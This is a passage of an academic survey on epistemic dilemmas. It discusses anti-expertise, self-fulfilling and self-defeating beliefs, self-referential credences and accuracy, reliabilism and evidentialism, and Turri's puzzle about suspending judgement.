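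There are independent reasons to doubt this view. If the book contained 1,000 such claims, the probability that at least one was false would exceed 0.9999. The author could then believe every claim in the book while declining to believe that one was false, even though that is better supported than any of them. Feldman and Conee also cannot accept the view, because they hold that a person ought to have whatever attitude is justified for her. If they think high probability is enough to justify a belief, they must say that the author ought to hold all 301 beliefs, and they can avoid the dilemma only by denying that she ought to be consistent.

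## A person whose belief would make itself false

The author's problem takes many beliefs, but a single belief can raise a similar one if holding it would affect whether it is true. Hughes takes an example from a 2006 paper by Odegard. A runner has compelling evidence that she will win a race. She also knows that if she believes she will win, she will become overconfident and lose. As she waits at the start, every attitude she could take seems to go against her evidence:

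- If she believes that she will win, she will notice that she believes it, and will then have excellent evidence that she is going to lose.
- If she believes that she will lose, she won't be overconfident, so her evidence will indicate that she is going to win.
- If she suspends judgement, she won't be overconfident either, so her evidence will again indicate that she is going to win.

The same problem arises whenever a person has good evidence that a claim is true if and only if she does not believe it. Philosophers call such a person an *anti-expert* about the claim. In *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, Tal and Silva quote a 1987 example from Roy Sorensen in which a student passes if and only if he studies, and studies if and only if he is not sure that he will pass. Another example, from the medieval logician John Buridan, is the sentence "I do not believe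 this sentence", which is true exactly when the person considering it doesn't believe it.

In most of the earlier cases two requirements conflicted, so a theorist could rank them or assign them to different senses of "ought". Hughes points out that neither is possible here, because a single requirement, to follow one's evidence, seems to rule out every option.

### Evidence before and after believing

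Feldman and Conee define justification in terms of the evidence a person has at the time. Before the runner makes up her mind, she is not overconfident, so her evidence supports believing that she will win. Once she believes it, her evidence supports the opposite, and she should stop. Her evidence then supports the belief again, and the cycle repeats without end. An evidentialist could instead ask which attitude would fit the evidence the runner would have after adopting it. But neither belief, disbelief nor suspension of judgment would, so on this reading she has no justified attitude.

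In *Evident, but rationally unacceptable*, Conee (1987) discusses a man called Galileo who is considering Buridan's sentence. Galileo knows that he doesn't yet believe the sentence, so he has conclusive evidence that it is true. Conee argues that he should suspend judgement anyway. Believing it would make it false, and believing that it is false would make it true, so he can avoid a mistake only by suspending judgement. He also loses nothing by doing so, since he could never have had a true belief in the sentence.

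Tal and Silva find a general principle in this argument: it is not rational for a person to believe p if she knows that believing it would make it false. The principle is very plausible, but it conflicts with the usual statement of evidentialism. In 2018 Feldman and Conee wrote that suspending judgement is justified when a person's evidence supports neither a proposition nor its negation. Galileo's evidence supports the sentence conclusively, so by this definition he is justified in believing it and not in suspending judgement. If people also ought to hold the attitudes that are justified for them, as Feldman and Conee think, he ought to believe something that he would make false by believing it.

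In 1987 Conee avoided this result by distinguishing having evidence that establishes a proposition from having sufficient grounds for accepting it. The two normally go together, but not for Galileo. *Evidence, reasons, and knowledge in the reasons-first program* goes further, arguing that it would be strange to say that someone in this position has any reason to believe the proposition, even though her evidence entails it. Conee explained why in 1994, holding that reasons to believe "pertain to gaining knowledge". Nobody can gain knowledge by forming a belief that she knows would then be false.

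Tal and Silva turn these remarks into a revised evidentialism. On one version, a person's total evidence makes it rational for her to believe p if and only if:

1. it strongly supports p; and
2. it is not rational for her to believe that she is not in a position to know p.

The runner meets the first condition but not the second, so she should not believe she will win. The thieves with the forged Brueghel meet both, because they have no reason to doubt that they are in a position to know what they have stolen. The revision therefore keeps the usual evidentialist verdict on the thieves.

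### Beliefs that would make themselves true

The revised view has trouble with the opposite kind of case, in which a belief would make itself true. Suppose that a billionaire will give you a million dollars if and only if you believe that you will be a millionaire, and that you can't become one any other way. You can't tell whether you will come to believe it, so your evidence is evenly balanced. The first condition then rules out both belief and disbelief, which leaves suspending judgement. But if you suspend judgement, you know that you won't get the money, so you should disbelieve that you will be a millionaire. You can keep that attitude and be right, but you would also have been right if you had believed that you would be a millionaire.

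Pruss (2018), in *Evidentialism, and self-defeating and self-guaranteeing beliefs*, uses a case like this against evidentialism. A mountaineer has to jump over a crevasse to survive. He knows that he will succeed if he believes he will, but he doesn't know whether he will come to believe it. William James used a version of this example to argue that practical reasons can make up for a lack of evidence. Pruss's argument doesn't rely on practical reasons. The mountaineer knows that this belief cannot be mistaken, and it is hard to see what more anyone could want from a belief.

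Tal and Silva observe that the revised view requires you to suspend judgement about the money and then to give up that attitude at once. Ordinary evidentialism faced the same complaint in the runner's case, so they doubt that the revision is an improvement. A defender could reply that your revisions end, unlike the runner's. Tal and Silva answer with a case in which a claim's chance of being true is always very slightly higher than your credence in it, so that you must raise your credence a vast number of times before you can stop. They admit that someone might still find an important difference between a long process and an endless one. There does seem to be one, because a person who follows the long process eventually reaches an attitude she can keep.

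They also question whether the endless revision is irrational. If Buridan's sentence is about what Galileo believes now, it may alternate between true and false, and nobody thinks it irrational to keep updating beliefs about the weather as it changes. This defence works less well for the runner. The race will have one result, which depends on whether she is overconfident when it begins. At breakfast she can believe that she will win, as long as she expects to stop believing it before the race. But at the start she is trying to settle a single question about the future, and accepting either answer gives her a reason to reject it.

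An evidentialist can deal with both kinds of case by dropping the first condition. On the simplest version of this view, it is rational to believe p if and only if one's evidence puts one in a position to know p. It is then rational for the mountaineer to believe that he will succeed, but not for the runner to believe that she will win. But this version makes every false belief irrational, including the thieves'. If we keep only the second condition instead, the thieves' belief is rational, but so is anything that a one-year-old believes. A child that young has no concept of being in a position to know something, so she can't rationally believe that she isn't in one. Tal and Silva endorse none of these principles without reservation.

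### How confident a person can be that she is wrong

The runner could also deny that she is an anti-expert. Sorensen argued in 1987 that nobody can have sufficient evidence for a claim of the form "p if and only if I don't believe p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains that a consistent person who knows what she believes cannot accept that she is an anti-expert. If she believes p, she also believes that she believes it, and these beliefs together imply that she is not an anti-expert about p. If she doesn't believe p, she knows that she doesn't, and this combined with the claim that she is an anti-expert implies p, which she would then have to believe.

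Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, prove limits of this kind for credences. Suppose we count a person as wrong about p if her credence in p is at least 0.5 and p is false, or if it is below 0.5 and p is true. Then:

1. Suppose that her credence in p is x, where x is at least 0.5.
2. She knows her own credences, so she is certain that she leans towards p.
3. Given that certainty, she is wrong about p if and only if p is false.
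4. Her credences obey the laws of probability, so her credence that p is false is 1 − x.
5. So her credence that she is wrong about p is 1 − x, which is at most 0.5.

If her credence x in p is below 0.5, she is wrong only if p is true, and her credence in that is x. So she can never be more than 0.5 confident that she is wrong about p, and this limit falls as her credence in p moves away from 0.5. Someone who is 0.9 confident of p can be only 0.1 confident that she is wrong about it.

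The limit rules out even modest self-doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person cannot coherently be more than 99 per cent confident of something while thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that she is highly confident of it and mistaken.

The proof assumes perfect self-knowledge, which nobody has. Christensen (2007) argues in *Epistemic Self-Respect* that even an ideally rational person would not be certain of her own credences, because she would have no grounds for certainty that she could not misjudge them. He imagines psychologists telling him that he, like most people, probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. He should take this seriously, but even supposing he has that credence, he should think the chance that he is the Messiah is less than one in a million. So it can be rational to think that one's own credence, whatever it is, is probably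 too high.

But the limit doesn't depend much on certainty. If the runner is only 95 per cent sure which way she leans, her credence that she is wrong can be at most 0.05 higher than before. If her coach's careful records make it 0.9 probable that she is an anti-expert about winning, her credence will still fall far short of that unless she breaks the laws of probability or loses track of her own opinions.

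### Changing one's mind about geology

Egan and Elga think that a person with evidence that she is an anti-expert on a subject should change her opinions about it instead of concluding that she is one. In their example, Professor X, a geologist, studies Professor Z's record and finds that Z's views about geology are highly inaccurate. She then discovers that she is Professor Z. She should revise her geological views so that they are no longer so inaccurate.

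How she should revise her opinions depends on whether her judgement is merely unreliable or anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to be wrong. We can treat her opinions as instrument readings, as with the hypoxic pilot. Suppose she started with a credence of 0.5 that a certain rock is volcanic and then judged that it is. If such judgements of hers are right half the time, she should go back to 0.5. If they are right only a tenth of the time, she should lower her credence to 0.1, because her judging that a rock is volcanic is good evidence that it isn't.

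The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Professor X needs a reason to revise. If she believes only that she used to be an anti-expert, she has no reason to change her present views. If she believes that she is one now, she breaks the limit. But she can apply the record to the opinion she started with. In concluding that this opinion is probably false, she gives it up, so she never has to hold an opinion that she thinks is probably wrong.

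This reply doesn't help the runner. Professor X's mistakes are about rocks, which don't change when she changes her mind, so her new opinion can be accurate. But the runner's chance of winning depends on what she believes at the start, so revising her opinion changes what her evidence supports.

Egan and Elga would advise her not to believe that she is an anti-expert, however good the evidence. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues against them that real people are sometimes more rational for considering themselves anti-experts. Conee also thinks that a person can have sufficient evidence that she is an anti-expert. If a hundred other athletes had lost races through overconfidence, the runner would be dogmatic to insist that she alone was immune. And rejecting the evidence cannot help with Buridan's sentence, because anyone who understands it can see that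 it is true if and only if she doesn't believe it.

BonJour's coherentism can explain why the runner should not believe that she will win. That belief is inconsistent with her knowledge that she holds it and her belief that holding it would make her lose. If she suspends judgement, her beliefs are consistent, but they entail that she will win, and she must violate the closure requirement by refusing to believe it. Coherentists already have a reason to reject closure in cases like the author's, where small risks of error add up. But the runner's premises may be nearly certain, in which case that reason doesn't apply and she would still have to violate closure. She would also fall short of BonJour's ideal of a responsible thinker.

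### When incoherent credences are more accurate

Suspending judgement is less likely to avoid the problem for someone who has credences, since even a middling credence can affect whether a claim is true. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts an example from Hilary Greaves. Alice hopes for a promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. She is bad at acting, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5.

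If Alice obeys the laws of probability and knows her own credences, she can't consistently have any credence that she will get the promotion. If her credence is 0.5 or above, she knows that she won't get it, so her credence should be 0. If her credence is below 0.5, she knows that she will get it, so her credence should be 1.

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie used claims of this kind to question whether credences should obey the laws of probability at all. A standard argument for those laws appeals to accuracy, measured by squared error, the squared distance from the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one). For any credences that break the laws, there are others that obey them and have a lower total error whatever the facts turn out to be. But Alice's credences affect the facts. The table shows how she would do with various credences in the claim that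 she will be promoted and in its denial:

| Credence in the claim | Credence in its denial | Is she promoted? | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes | 1.125 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | Yes | about 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | No | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 |

The first four pairs obey the laws of probability, which require the two credences to add up to 1. The lowest total error Alice can have within those laws is 0.5. If her credence c in the claim is at least 0.5, the claim is false and her total error is 2c², which is at least 0.5. If c is below 0.5, the claim is true and her total error is 2(1 − c)², which is more than 0.5. But if she is 0.5 confident that she will be promoted and certain that she won't be, her total error is 0.25. She isn't promoted, so her credence in the denial is perfectly accurate, and her credence in the claim is as low as it can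 be without making the claim true.

By the standard argument, Alice should replace this last pair with credences of 0.25 and 0.75, because her error would fall from 0.25 to 0.125 if the claim stayed false and from 1.25 to 1.125 if it were true. But making the change would make the claim true, so her error would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. Caie concluded that someone who cares about accuracy should compare how accurate she would be after adopting each set of credences, and by that test Alice should have credences that break the laws of probability.

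Campbell-Moore shows that the same test can also require people to have negative credences, to be mistaken about their own credences, and to give different credences to logically equivalent sentences. What it requires also depends on how we measure error. She therefore rejects the test and suggests that people should judge possible credences from the standpoint of the ones they already have. For example, if Alice is 0.5 confident that she will be promoted and doesn't consider how her credences affect the outcome, her current credences have an expected error of 0.5 and the incoherent pair has an expected error of 0.75, so she has no reason to switch. But once she notices that her credence is 0.5, she knows she won't be promoted, and she again has a reason to change her credences.

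Caie's result is therefore good evidence that coherent attitudes are not always the most accurate ones, but it is a weaker argument for being incoherent. It counts against coherentists who value coherence as a means to accuracy, but not against those who think that attitudes should fit together for some other reason.

### What a reliabilist can say

Reliabilists also value truth, but Caie's result doesn't commit Goldman's theory to incoherence, because the theory judges the processes that lead to Alice's beliefs. It doesn't tell her to choose the most accurate attitudes she could have, or require her to form any beliefs. A reliabilist could, however, extend the theory to credences and judge a process by how accurate its results are. A process that regularly gave people like Alice credences of 0.5 and 1 would then do better than any that obeyed the laws of probability. The reliabilist would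 have to recommend that process or count coherence as important in its own right.

The runner's case is easier for a reliabilist, though it exposes an oddity in how Goldman measures the reliability of inference. Suppose she reasons that she will win if she doesn't believe she will, that she doesn't believe it, and that she will therefore win. The argument is valid, and its premises are true when she begins. But believing the conclusion makes both it and her second premise false. Valid inference almost never goes wrong in this way, so her process is extremely reliable if it is described broadly as valid inference. Described more narrowly, as inferring a claim that becomes false when she believes it, the process always fails. The narrower description is better because it includes the feature that makes her belief false. Her belief that she will win is then unjustified, and she can suspend judgement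 without breaking any reliabilist rule.

### One false belief in exchange for many true ones

A theory that values true belief may seem to permit a person to believe something false for the sake of gaining true beliefs. Selim Berker made this objection in two papers in 2013. In one of his cases, which comes from Richard Fumerton, an atheist scientist needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. She is a terrible liar, so she can get the money only by coming to believe in God. The grant would let her make discoveries and gain many true beliefs, but these would not justify her belief in God.

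Greaves gives a more precise case in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. If she is certain that there is one, each will come out with a probability of 0.5. If she trusts her eyes, she makes no error about the first child, but the best credence she can have about each of the others is 0.5, which gives a total squared error of 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If she denies what she sees, her error about the first child is 1, but she can be certain, and right, that the other ten will come out, so her total error is only 1. Intuitively, Emily should believe her eyes, but Greaves found no way of choosing credences by their expected accuracy that gives this answer.

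Berker thinks that reliabilism is open to the same criticism because it is a form of epistemic consequentialism, the view that we should assess beliefs by how well they promote the goal of true belief. John Rawls complained that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons when they let one person's gain make up for another's loss. Berker similarly complains that epistemic consequentialists ignore the separateness of propositions.

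Goldman replied in 2015 that Berker had misconstrued process reliabilism, on which a belief's justification depends on the process that produced it, not on what the belief later causes. The scientist believes in God because she wants a grant, and wishful thinking is an unreliable way of forming beliefs. The truths she discovers later make no difference, however many there are, because they are not products of that process. Likewise, Emily would have to ignore her eyes to deny that there is a child in front of her, and that is also an unreliable way of forming beliefs.

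This answers both cases, but Berker also has a case in which the trade-off occurs within a single process. Whenever a man considers whether a number is prime, he concludes that it isn't. Only 78,498 of the first million numbers are prime, so if the numbers he considers are a fair sample of that million, he is right about 92 per cent of the time. On Goldman's principles, his belief that 17 is not prime seems justified, because he would be right about so many other numbers.

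Goldman's clause about defeat can help if the man can divide, because he then has another reliable process available that would show him that 17 is prime. But if he can't do arithmetic, the clause doesn't apply, and the reliabilist must either accept that his belief is justified or describe his process more narrowly. Berker is therefore right that reliabilism lets success on some questions justify beliefs about others. But any theory that judges beliefs by a general method does this to some extent, and the result looks objectionable here mainly because the man's method doesn't depend on which number he is considering.

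Under evidentialism, only the evidence for a claim matters, not the effects of believing it. This is why evidentialism gives the right answer about Emily and the scientist but has trouble with the runner. Conee's repair takes account of one effect of believing, which is whether the belief makes itself true or false. An evidentialist can accept this repair without letting Emily deny what she sees, because her denial would be false however much it helped her predict what the other children will do.

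### Indeterminacy, sets of credences and dilemmas

According to Hughes, Caie argued in a 2012 paper that a person can avoid the dilemma if it is indeterminate which attitude she has. If there is no fact about whether the runner believes that she will win, she neither clearly makes the claim false nor clearly ignores her evidence. Nick Leonard finds problems with this view and proposes instead that it is indeterminate which attitude she *should* have. He says the same about Aisha. He argues that Conee's advice to suspend judgement and Sorensen's advice to reject the evidence both fail for some versions of the puzzle. His own proposal has an advantage when the runner knows what she believes, because it does not depend on any doubt about her state of mind, but it gives her no guidance at the start of the race.

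Campbell-Moore explores a similar idea for credences, using a set of probability functions to represent a person's confidence. Each function assigns one credence to each claim, so a set can represent someone who has no single credence in a claim. Suppose Alice's set contains two functions, one giving her promotion a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. If her actual credence were 0, she would be promoted, so she should move to 1, but if it were 1, she would not be promoted, so she should move to 0. These moves only swap the two functions, so the set as a whole can stay the same.

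In a related approach, Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability. A Kripkean Proposal*, gives some claims about their own probability a range of values rather than a single one. A drawback is that some of the usual laws of probability no longer hold. For example, a sentence of the form "p or not p" does not always have a probability of 1.

Sets of functions deal with Alice's case only if her boss's rule is about a single credence. He could instead promote her unless every function in her set gives her promotion a probability of at least 0.5. With the two functions above, she would be promoted, and if she knew this, she should become certain of it. But then every function in her set would give her promotion a probability of 1, and she would not be promoted.

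Hughes reports that Thomas Brouwer and Graham Priest argue that these are real dilemmas, in which a person is irrational whatever attitude she has. The runner may still not be in a strict dilemma, because even if all three of her options are irrational, suspending judgement is the best of them. It lets her avoid a false belief, and the only truth she misses is one that she could not have believed while it was true. Alice has no neutral attitude, since any credence she knows she has gives her a reason to change it. Her options still differ in accuracy, and 0.5 is the most accurate coherent credence, although at 0.5 she can tell that she won't be promoted.

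## A hundred mathematicians who advise against suspending judgement

Suspending judgement was the runner's best option, and many philosophers recommend it for Aisha. Turri's *A puzzle about withholding* (2012) describes a case in which the evidence seems to count against suspending judgement too. A hundred eminent mathematicians spend hours discussing whether a set of axioms entails a certain claim. Let P be the proposition that it does. You wait outside, unable to hear them. You understand the question but have no evidence about it, and nothing practical depends on the answer. As the mathematicians leave, each tells you only that you should not suspend judgement about P.

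Nothing you have heard favours P over its negation, so you should neither believe nor disbelieve P. Normally you would suspend judgement, but a hundred sincere experts have advised against it. If they had all advised you not to believe P, you should not have believed it, and the same goes for disbelieving it. Turri sees no obvious reason why advice against suspending should be different. If it isn't, you go wrong whatever you do, and Hughes points out that you can know this.

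The puzzle relies on three common assumptions:

- Anyone considering a proposition must believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgement.
- Any body of evidence justifies at least one of these attitudes. (Turri calls this "Optimism".)
- Only a person's evidence determines which attitude is epistemically proper for her, at least when nothing practical is at stake.

If all three claims are true, you must have some justified attitude towards P. The case most strongly challenges the second claim, which evidentialists assume when they say that a person with balanced evidence can always suspend judgement.

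Turri blocks some easy replies. The advice isn't impossible to follow, since you could follow it by believing P or by disbelieving it. Nor do the mathematicians realise that you have nothing else to go on. They reasonably but wrongly think you have evidence that makes it hard to choose between believing P and suspending judgement, so they expect their advice to make your choice easy. (You must not know that they think this, or their advice would be a good reason to believe P.)

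### Taking no attitude

You could perhaps stop considering P and take no attitude towards it. Turri calls this withdrawing, and compares it to walking away from a balance scale instead of standing at its centre. But the mathematicians could have advised you not to remain noncommittal in any way. Withdrawing would then go against their advice as much as suspending judgement would, and you could follow it only by choosing arbitrarily between belief and disbelief.

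Alexander, in *The Problem of Respecting Higher-Order Doubt* (2013), reaches a similar impasse without any testimony. The members of a jury agree that the evidence does not show the defendant to be innocent, but they disagree about whether it justifies believing that he is guilty or only suspending judgement. One juror finds the arguments on both sides equally strong, so he justifiably suspends judgement about which attitude is justified. Feldman holds that nobody should believe something while doubting whether that belief is justified. Alexander extends this to the other attitudes:

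1. An attitude is justified only if the person does not justifiably doubt or deny that it is.
2. The juror justifiably doubts that believing in the defendant's guilt is justified.
3. He also justifiably doubts that suspending judgement about it is justified.
4. He justifiably denies that disbelieving it is justified.
5. So none of the three attitudes is justified for him.

Alexander recommends that the juror withdraw. He draws on Mark Nelson's argument that we have no positive epistemic duties. A glance at a city street justifies countless beliefs, but nobody is obliged to form them all, or to suspend judgement about whether a particular pedestrian prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Stapleford and McCain's *Epistemic Dilemmas, Epistemic Quasi-Dilemmas, and Quasi-Epistemic Dilemmas* goes further, arguing that epistemic dilemmas never arise, because we never have a duty to adopt a particular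 attitude towards a particular proposition.

Alexander himself doesn't think withdrawing removes the dilemma. A chess player who will lose whichever move he makes can leave the table, but that does not give him a good move. Withdrawing is also less practical for a juror than for someone idly looking at a street, because the juror has to vote and can hardly stop considering whether the defendant is guilty.

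One could instead question the juror's doubt. Eyal Tal's *A Dilemma for Higher-Level Suspension* (2022) argues that if a person who doubts whether her own attitude is rational can justify keeping it, she is treating it as rational after all, and if she can't, it is arbitrary by her own standards. This is a good argument against keeping an attitude while doubting whether it is rational, but Alexander also rejects that combination, and a juror who has withdrawn has no attitude to justify.

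### Suspending judgement without a reason to

Conee suggested in his 1994 discussion of the runner that lacking reasons to accept or deny a claim is itself a reason to suspend judgement about it. Turri replies that the unanimous advice of a hundred experts against suspending judgement may outweigh this reason.

Juan Comesaña gives a better reply in *On A Puzzle About Withholding* (2013). He argues that evidence justifies belief by supporting a proposition and disbelief by supporting its negation, but justifies suspending judgement by supporting neither. The mathematicians' advice therefore has no evidence for suspending judgement to outweigh. It supports neither P nor its negation, so you should still suspend judgement. You may also conclude that the mathematicians accept one answer themselves, but that you don't know which. Comesaña thinks this makes the result much less surprising.

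*When in Doubt, Withhold* (Flowerree 2021) likewise treats suspending judgement as what remains when the evidence is too weak for belief or disbelief. On this view, you can even work out that the mathematicians' advice is mistaken, because you know that you have no good evidence for or against P and that suspending judgement is right in that situation.

Turri's stipulations make this reply stronger. The mathematicians are experts on P, but they are wrong about what evidence you have, and you know more about that than they do. If they meant only that someone with their evidence should not suspend judgement, they may well be right, but you don't have their evidence.

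Conee applies the same idea to evidence that every attitude is irrational, a possibility that Lasonen-Aarnio raised. Suppose a fairly reliable forecaster has predicted rain in two days. A trustworthy source then tells you that you have taken a drug, and that whatever attitude you adopt towards this prediction will almost certainly be unjustified. Conee considers three versions of the warning:

| What the source says | Conee's verdict |
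|---|---|
| Every attitude is almost certainly unjustified | Keep believing that it will rain |
| The same, but belief is especially likely to be unjustified | Suspend judgement |
| There is almost no chance that belief or suspending judgement is justified, and disbelief is unjustified too | Suspend judgement |

In the first version, Conee thinks the warning is too indiscriminate and mysterious to count against any attitude. This is questionable, because if a warning against belief alone would have defeated your belief, it is odd that adding warnings against the alternatives would prevent that. But Conee doesn't need this verdict. Even if the warning defeats your belief, you can suspend judgement, as in the other versions. Suspending judgement doesn't depend on support for any proposition, so a defeater has no such support to remove.

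Alexander would say that this begs the question. He accepts that lacking justification for belief and disbelief gives a person some justification for suspending judgement, but he thinks a doubt like the juror's can defeat it. To say that suspending is justified *all things considered* whenever belief and disbelief are not is to deny that the dilemma exists. Conee does argue for the stronger claim, but the strength of his argument depends on what suspending judgement is. He thinks it is just considering a proposition without judging it true or false. *Suspension and Scepticism* (2026) finds a similar conception in ancient Pyrrhonian scepticism and in Descartes, against the recent view that suspending requires a distinctive mental state. If the recent view is right, it is less clear that nothing could count against suspending.

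Some philosophers who think that people need reasons to suspend judgement use these reasons to explain why nobody may believe either answer when the evidence is tied. In *The puzzle of defeated suspension*, Vollmer shows that if something defeats the reasons, these philosophers must either accept a dilemma or relax this ban on belief. Conee avoids the choice because he never explained the ban with reasons for suspending.

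His view has the drawback of conflicting with the enkratic requirement, because he accepts that you can be justified in suspending judgement while also justifiably believing that you are not. You might find this strange, he says, but you could sensibly add that nothing supports either answer and that you therefore accept neither. Flowerree's reply avoids the problem for anyone who can see that the advice is wrong, but an oracle could deny the theory of suspending judgement too. Conee replies that the theory can be true even if you are not justified in believing it. You would then be in much the same position as Mabel, except that she could make her attitudes fit together by believing what Miss Marple said the clues supported, whereas the mathematicians have not told you which answer to accept.

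### When a person can't tell what the evidence supports

The juror's case needs a different reply, because he doesn't know whether his evidence is too weak for belief. Flowerree argues that being unable to tell what one's evidence supports is itself a reason to suspend judgement. Suppose you could calculate the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, but after several hours of work you still aren't confident of the answer. You know that your evidence settles the matter, so it doesn't support suspending judgement, but you should suspend judgement anyway.

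Intuitively, it makes sense to say, "I can't tell whether the evidence shows that he is guilty, so I suspend judgement," but not, "I can't tell whether the evidence shows that he is guilty, so I believe that he is." Alexander's principle forbids both suspending judgement and believing in this situation. Flowerree reasonably takes the difference between them as a reason to restrict the principle to belief and disbelief.

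This solution allows two people with the same evidence to have different justified attitudes. Suppose Sherlock Holmes and Watson have the same clues, but only Holmes can see that they clear Moriarty of a crime. Holmes should believe that Moriarty is innocent, and Watson should suspend judgement. An evidentialist might reply that Watson lacks a piece of evidence, namely that the clues support Moriarty's innocence. Flowerree answers that the clues must already support it, or Watson would have nothing to work out.

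Flowerree calls the result harmless because the clues still support only one attitude. But the result conflicts with Feldman and Conee's definition, which makes the justified attitude depend on the evidence alone. Flowerree's own rules need a further change. One requires a person to believe whatever her evidence supports strongly enough, and another requires her to suspend judgement if she can't appreciate what it supports. Watson can't obey both, so the first rule should apply only to people who can base a belief on the evidence they have.

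### Kinds of neutrality

Lord and Sylvan (2024), in *Beginning in Wonder*, try to find a kind of suspension that no testimony can rule out. They had previously argued that a warning like Aisha's gives a pilot decisive reason to suspend judgement, but an oracle could then tell her that she has no sufficient reason to. They now distinguish four ways of being neutral about a question:

- *Strongly closed-minded*: treating the evidence as insufficient and being disposed to ignore anything new. Some Buddhist philosophers take this attitude to metaphysical questions, which they reject as one might reject the question of which direction a fire went when it went out.
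- *Weakly closed-minded*: setting the question aside for now, as many religious agnostics do, while remaining open to persuasion later.
- *Weakly open-minded*: still trying to settle the question.
- *Strongly open-minded*: merely wondering about the question, and being ready to respond to reasons that bear on it.

They think an oracle can defeat the reasons for some of these attitudes, but that the last is always permissible. It is even compatible with belief, since a philosopher can accept a theory and still wonder whether it is true.

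Because you can wonder about P while believing it, disbelieving it or doing neither, permission to wonder is of limited help with the mathematicians. You still need to know which of the three is permissible. If you do neither, you go against their advice not to remain noncommittal, however open-minded you are. You could reply that having no commitment needs no justification. But then the permission to wonder no longer solves the problem, and Alexander's claim that nobody is obliged to take an attitude would work just as well.

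*The torments of Tantalus and radical suspension* (2026) describes radical suspension, a more complete kind of neutrality in which a person has no credence in a proposition at all. It argues that this is the only option that isn't irrational in some cases where a person's attitudes undermine themselves. Radical suspension might suit Alice, whose credence affects whether she is promoted. But whether the axioms entail the claim does not depend on what you think, so this argument gives you no reason to avoid having a credence in P.

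### Reliabilism about suspending judgement

Goldman's principles don't settle whether you may suspend judgement about P. Suspending judgement is neither true nor false, so a process that led only to suspensions of judgement would have no reliability score.

A reliabilist could adapt Conee's idea and hold that suspending judgement is justified when no reliable process available to a person would lead her to believe or disbelieve the proposition. You have no reliable way to get from the mathematicians' advice to an answer about P, so you may suspend judgement. But this account ignores how you came to suspend judgement. Someone who did so because of a coin toss would be as justified as someone who noticed that she had no evidence, which is a strange result for a theory on which a belief's justification depends on how it was formed.

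She could instead judge a process by the beliefs it prevents. Suppose that two people each suspend judgement on 100 questions. If they had given their best guesses, the first would have been right 55 times and the second 98 times. The first person's caution seems reasonable and the second's excessive. People who know only what you know about P would do no better than chance by guessing, so on this measure too you should suspend judgement. However, the measure depends on beliefs that nobody formed. It also penalises people for missing truths, whereas Goldman's measure depends only on how many of the beliefs a process produces are true.

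Simion (2024) argues in *Inquiry and Permissible Suspension* that suspending judgement is doxastically justified if it results from properly functioning processes whose purpose is to generate knowledge. These processes respond to signs of ignorance as well as signs of knowledge. On this account, the thief who suspends judgement out of perversity is wrong to do so because he is resisting his evidence. But the account replaces the proportion of true beliefs with proper function as the test of justification, so adopting it means giving up simple reliabilism.

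Ernest Sosa has a related theory for assessing whether suspending judgement is accurate and "apt". Bernecker and Rosa (2025), in *On the accuracy and aptness of suspension*, object that the theory makes accurate and apt suspension both too easy and too hard.

### Coherence with the belief that no attitude is right

Suppose you accept the mathematicians' advice and conclude that no attitude towards P is right. This conclusion is consistent with both P and its negation, so BonJour's first criterion favours neither. But if you came to believe P or its negation, that belief would have few links to your others, and you would have no grounds for thinking it likely to be true. Suspending judgement avoids both faults because it adds no belief about P, so BonJour's coherentism seems to favour it. As in Mabel's case, however, his criteria don't cover the conflict between suspending judgement and thinking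 that you shouldn't.

If you believe that none of the three attitudes to P is right, the enkratic requirement forbids all of them. To satisfy it while still considering P, you would have to give up that belief. Whether this would make your beliefs more coherent depends on what else you believe. If you think that in every case at least one attitude is justified, you can't also accept both the advice and your own assessment that nothing favours either answer. Mathematicians have no special authority about justification, so distrusting them on this point would require you to change few of your other beliefs. But Turri allows that they may also be trained epistemologists. You would then have to weigh their advice against your own theory of justification, and BonJour gives no rule for doing that.

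## Whether demands that cannot all be met count against a theory

Using a dilemma to test a theory assumes that a good theory would not make demands that cannot all be met. Many philosophers find this too obvious to argue for. In 2013, John Gibbons called the idea that someone might be required both to believe something and not to believe it "absurd" and "an abyss". Hughes replies that Gibbons gives no argument against the idea. If people can face such conflicting requirements, a theory that implies the thieves with the forged Brueghel face them may be describing their position correctly.

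Worsnip has a more practical reason for avoiding dilemmas. Epistemologists often reject a proposed requirement because it conflicts with one they are more confident of. In a passage that Hughes quotes, Worsnip warns that if we allow dilemmas, "we can never show a putative requirement of rationality to be false" in this way. For example, if somebody proposed that people should form no beliefs on Tuesdays, we could object that this conflicts with the evidential requirement, but the proposer could answer that both requirements are genuine and that everyone faces dilemmas on Tuesdays.

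Hughes answers that we should still prefer theories that are simple, consistent and coherent. The Tuesday rule explains nothing, so a theory is better without it. This reply deals with silly rules but is harder to apply to serious ones, because philosophers disagree about what a theory needs to explain. It helps to ask first whether breaking a proposed requirement is a mistake when nothing conflicts with it. Believing both p and not-p about an everyday matter is a mistake, unlike believing a well-supported truth on a Tuesday. If a requirement passes this check, a conflict in other cases is evidence against it but does not refute it.

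Simplicity can also count against dilemmas. Smithies objects that theories that accept them need two basic requirements, where a rival may need only one. Hughes replies that fitting the data matters more than simplicity, and that the rivals often need extra claims, such as a special sense of "ought".

Hughes thinks this dispute reflects two general pictures of epistemic norms. On the first, people can always find out what the norms require, the norms give useful guidance and never demand more than people can do, and breaking them is closely tied to deserving blame. On the second, none of this is true in general. The two pictures agree about most cases, but the first obviously rules out dilemmas, while the second may well allow them. Most objections to dilemmas assume that norms are tied to access, guidance, ability or blame, so each objection is only as strong as the case for the tie it assumes.

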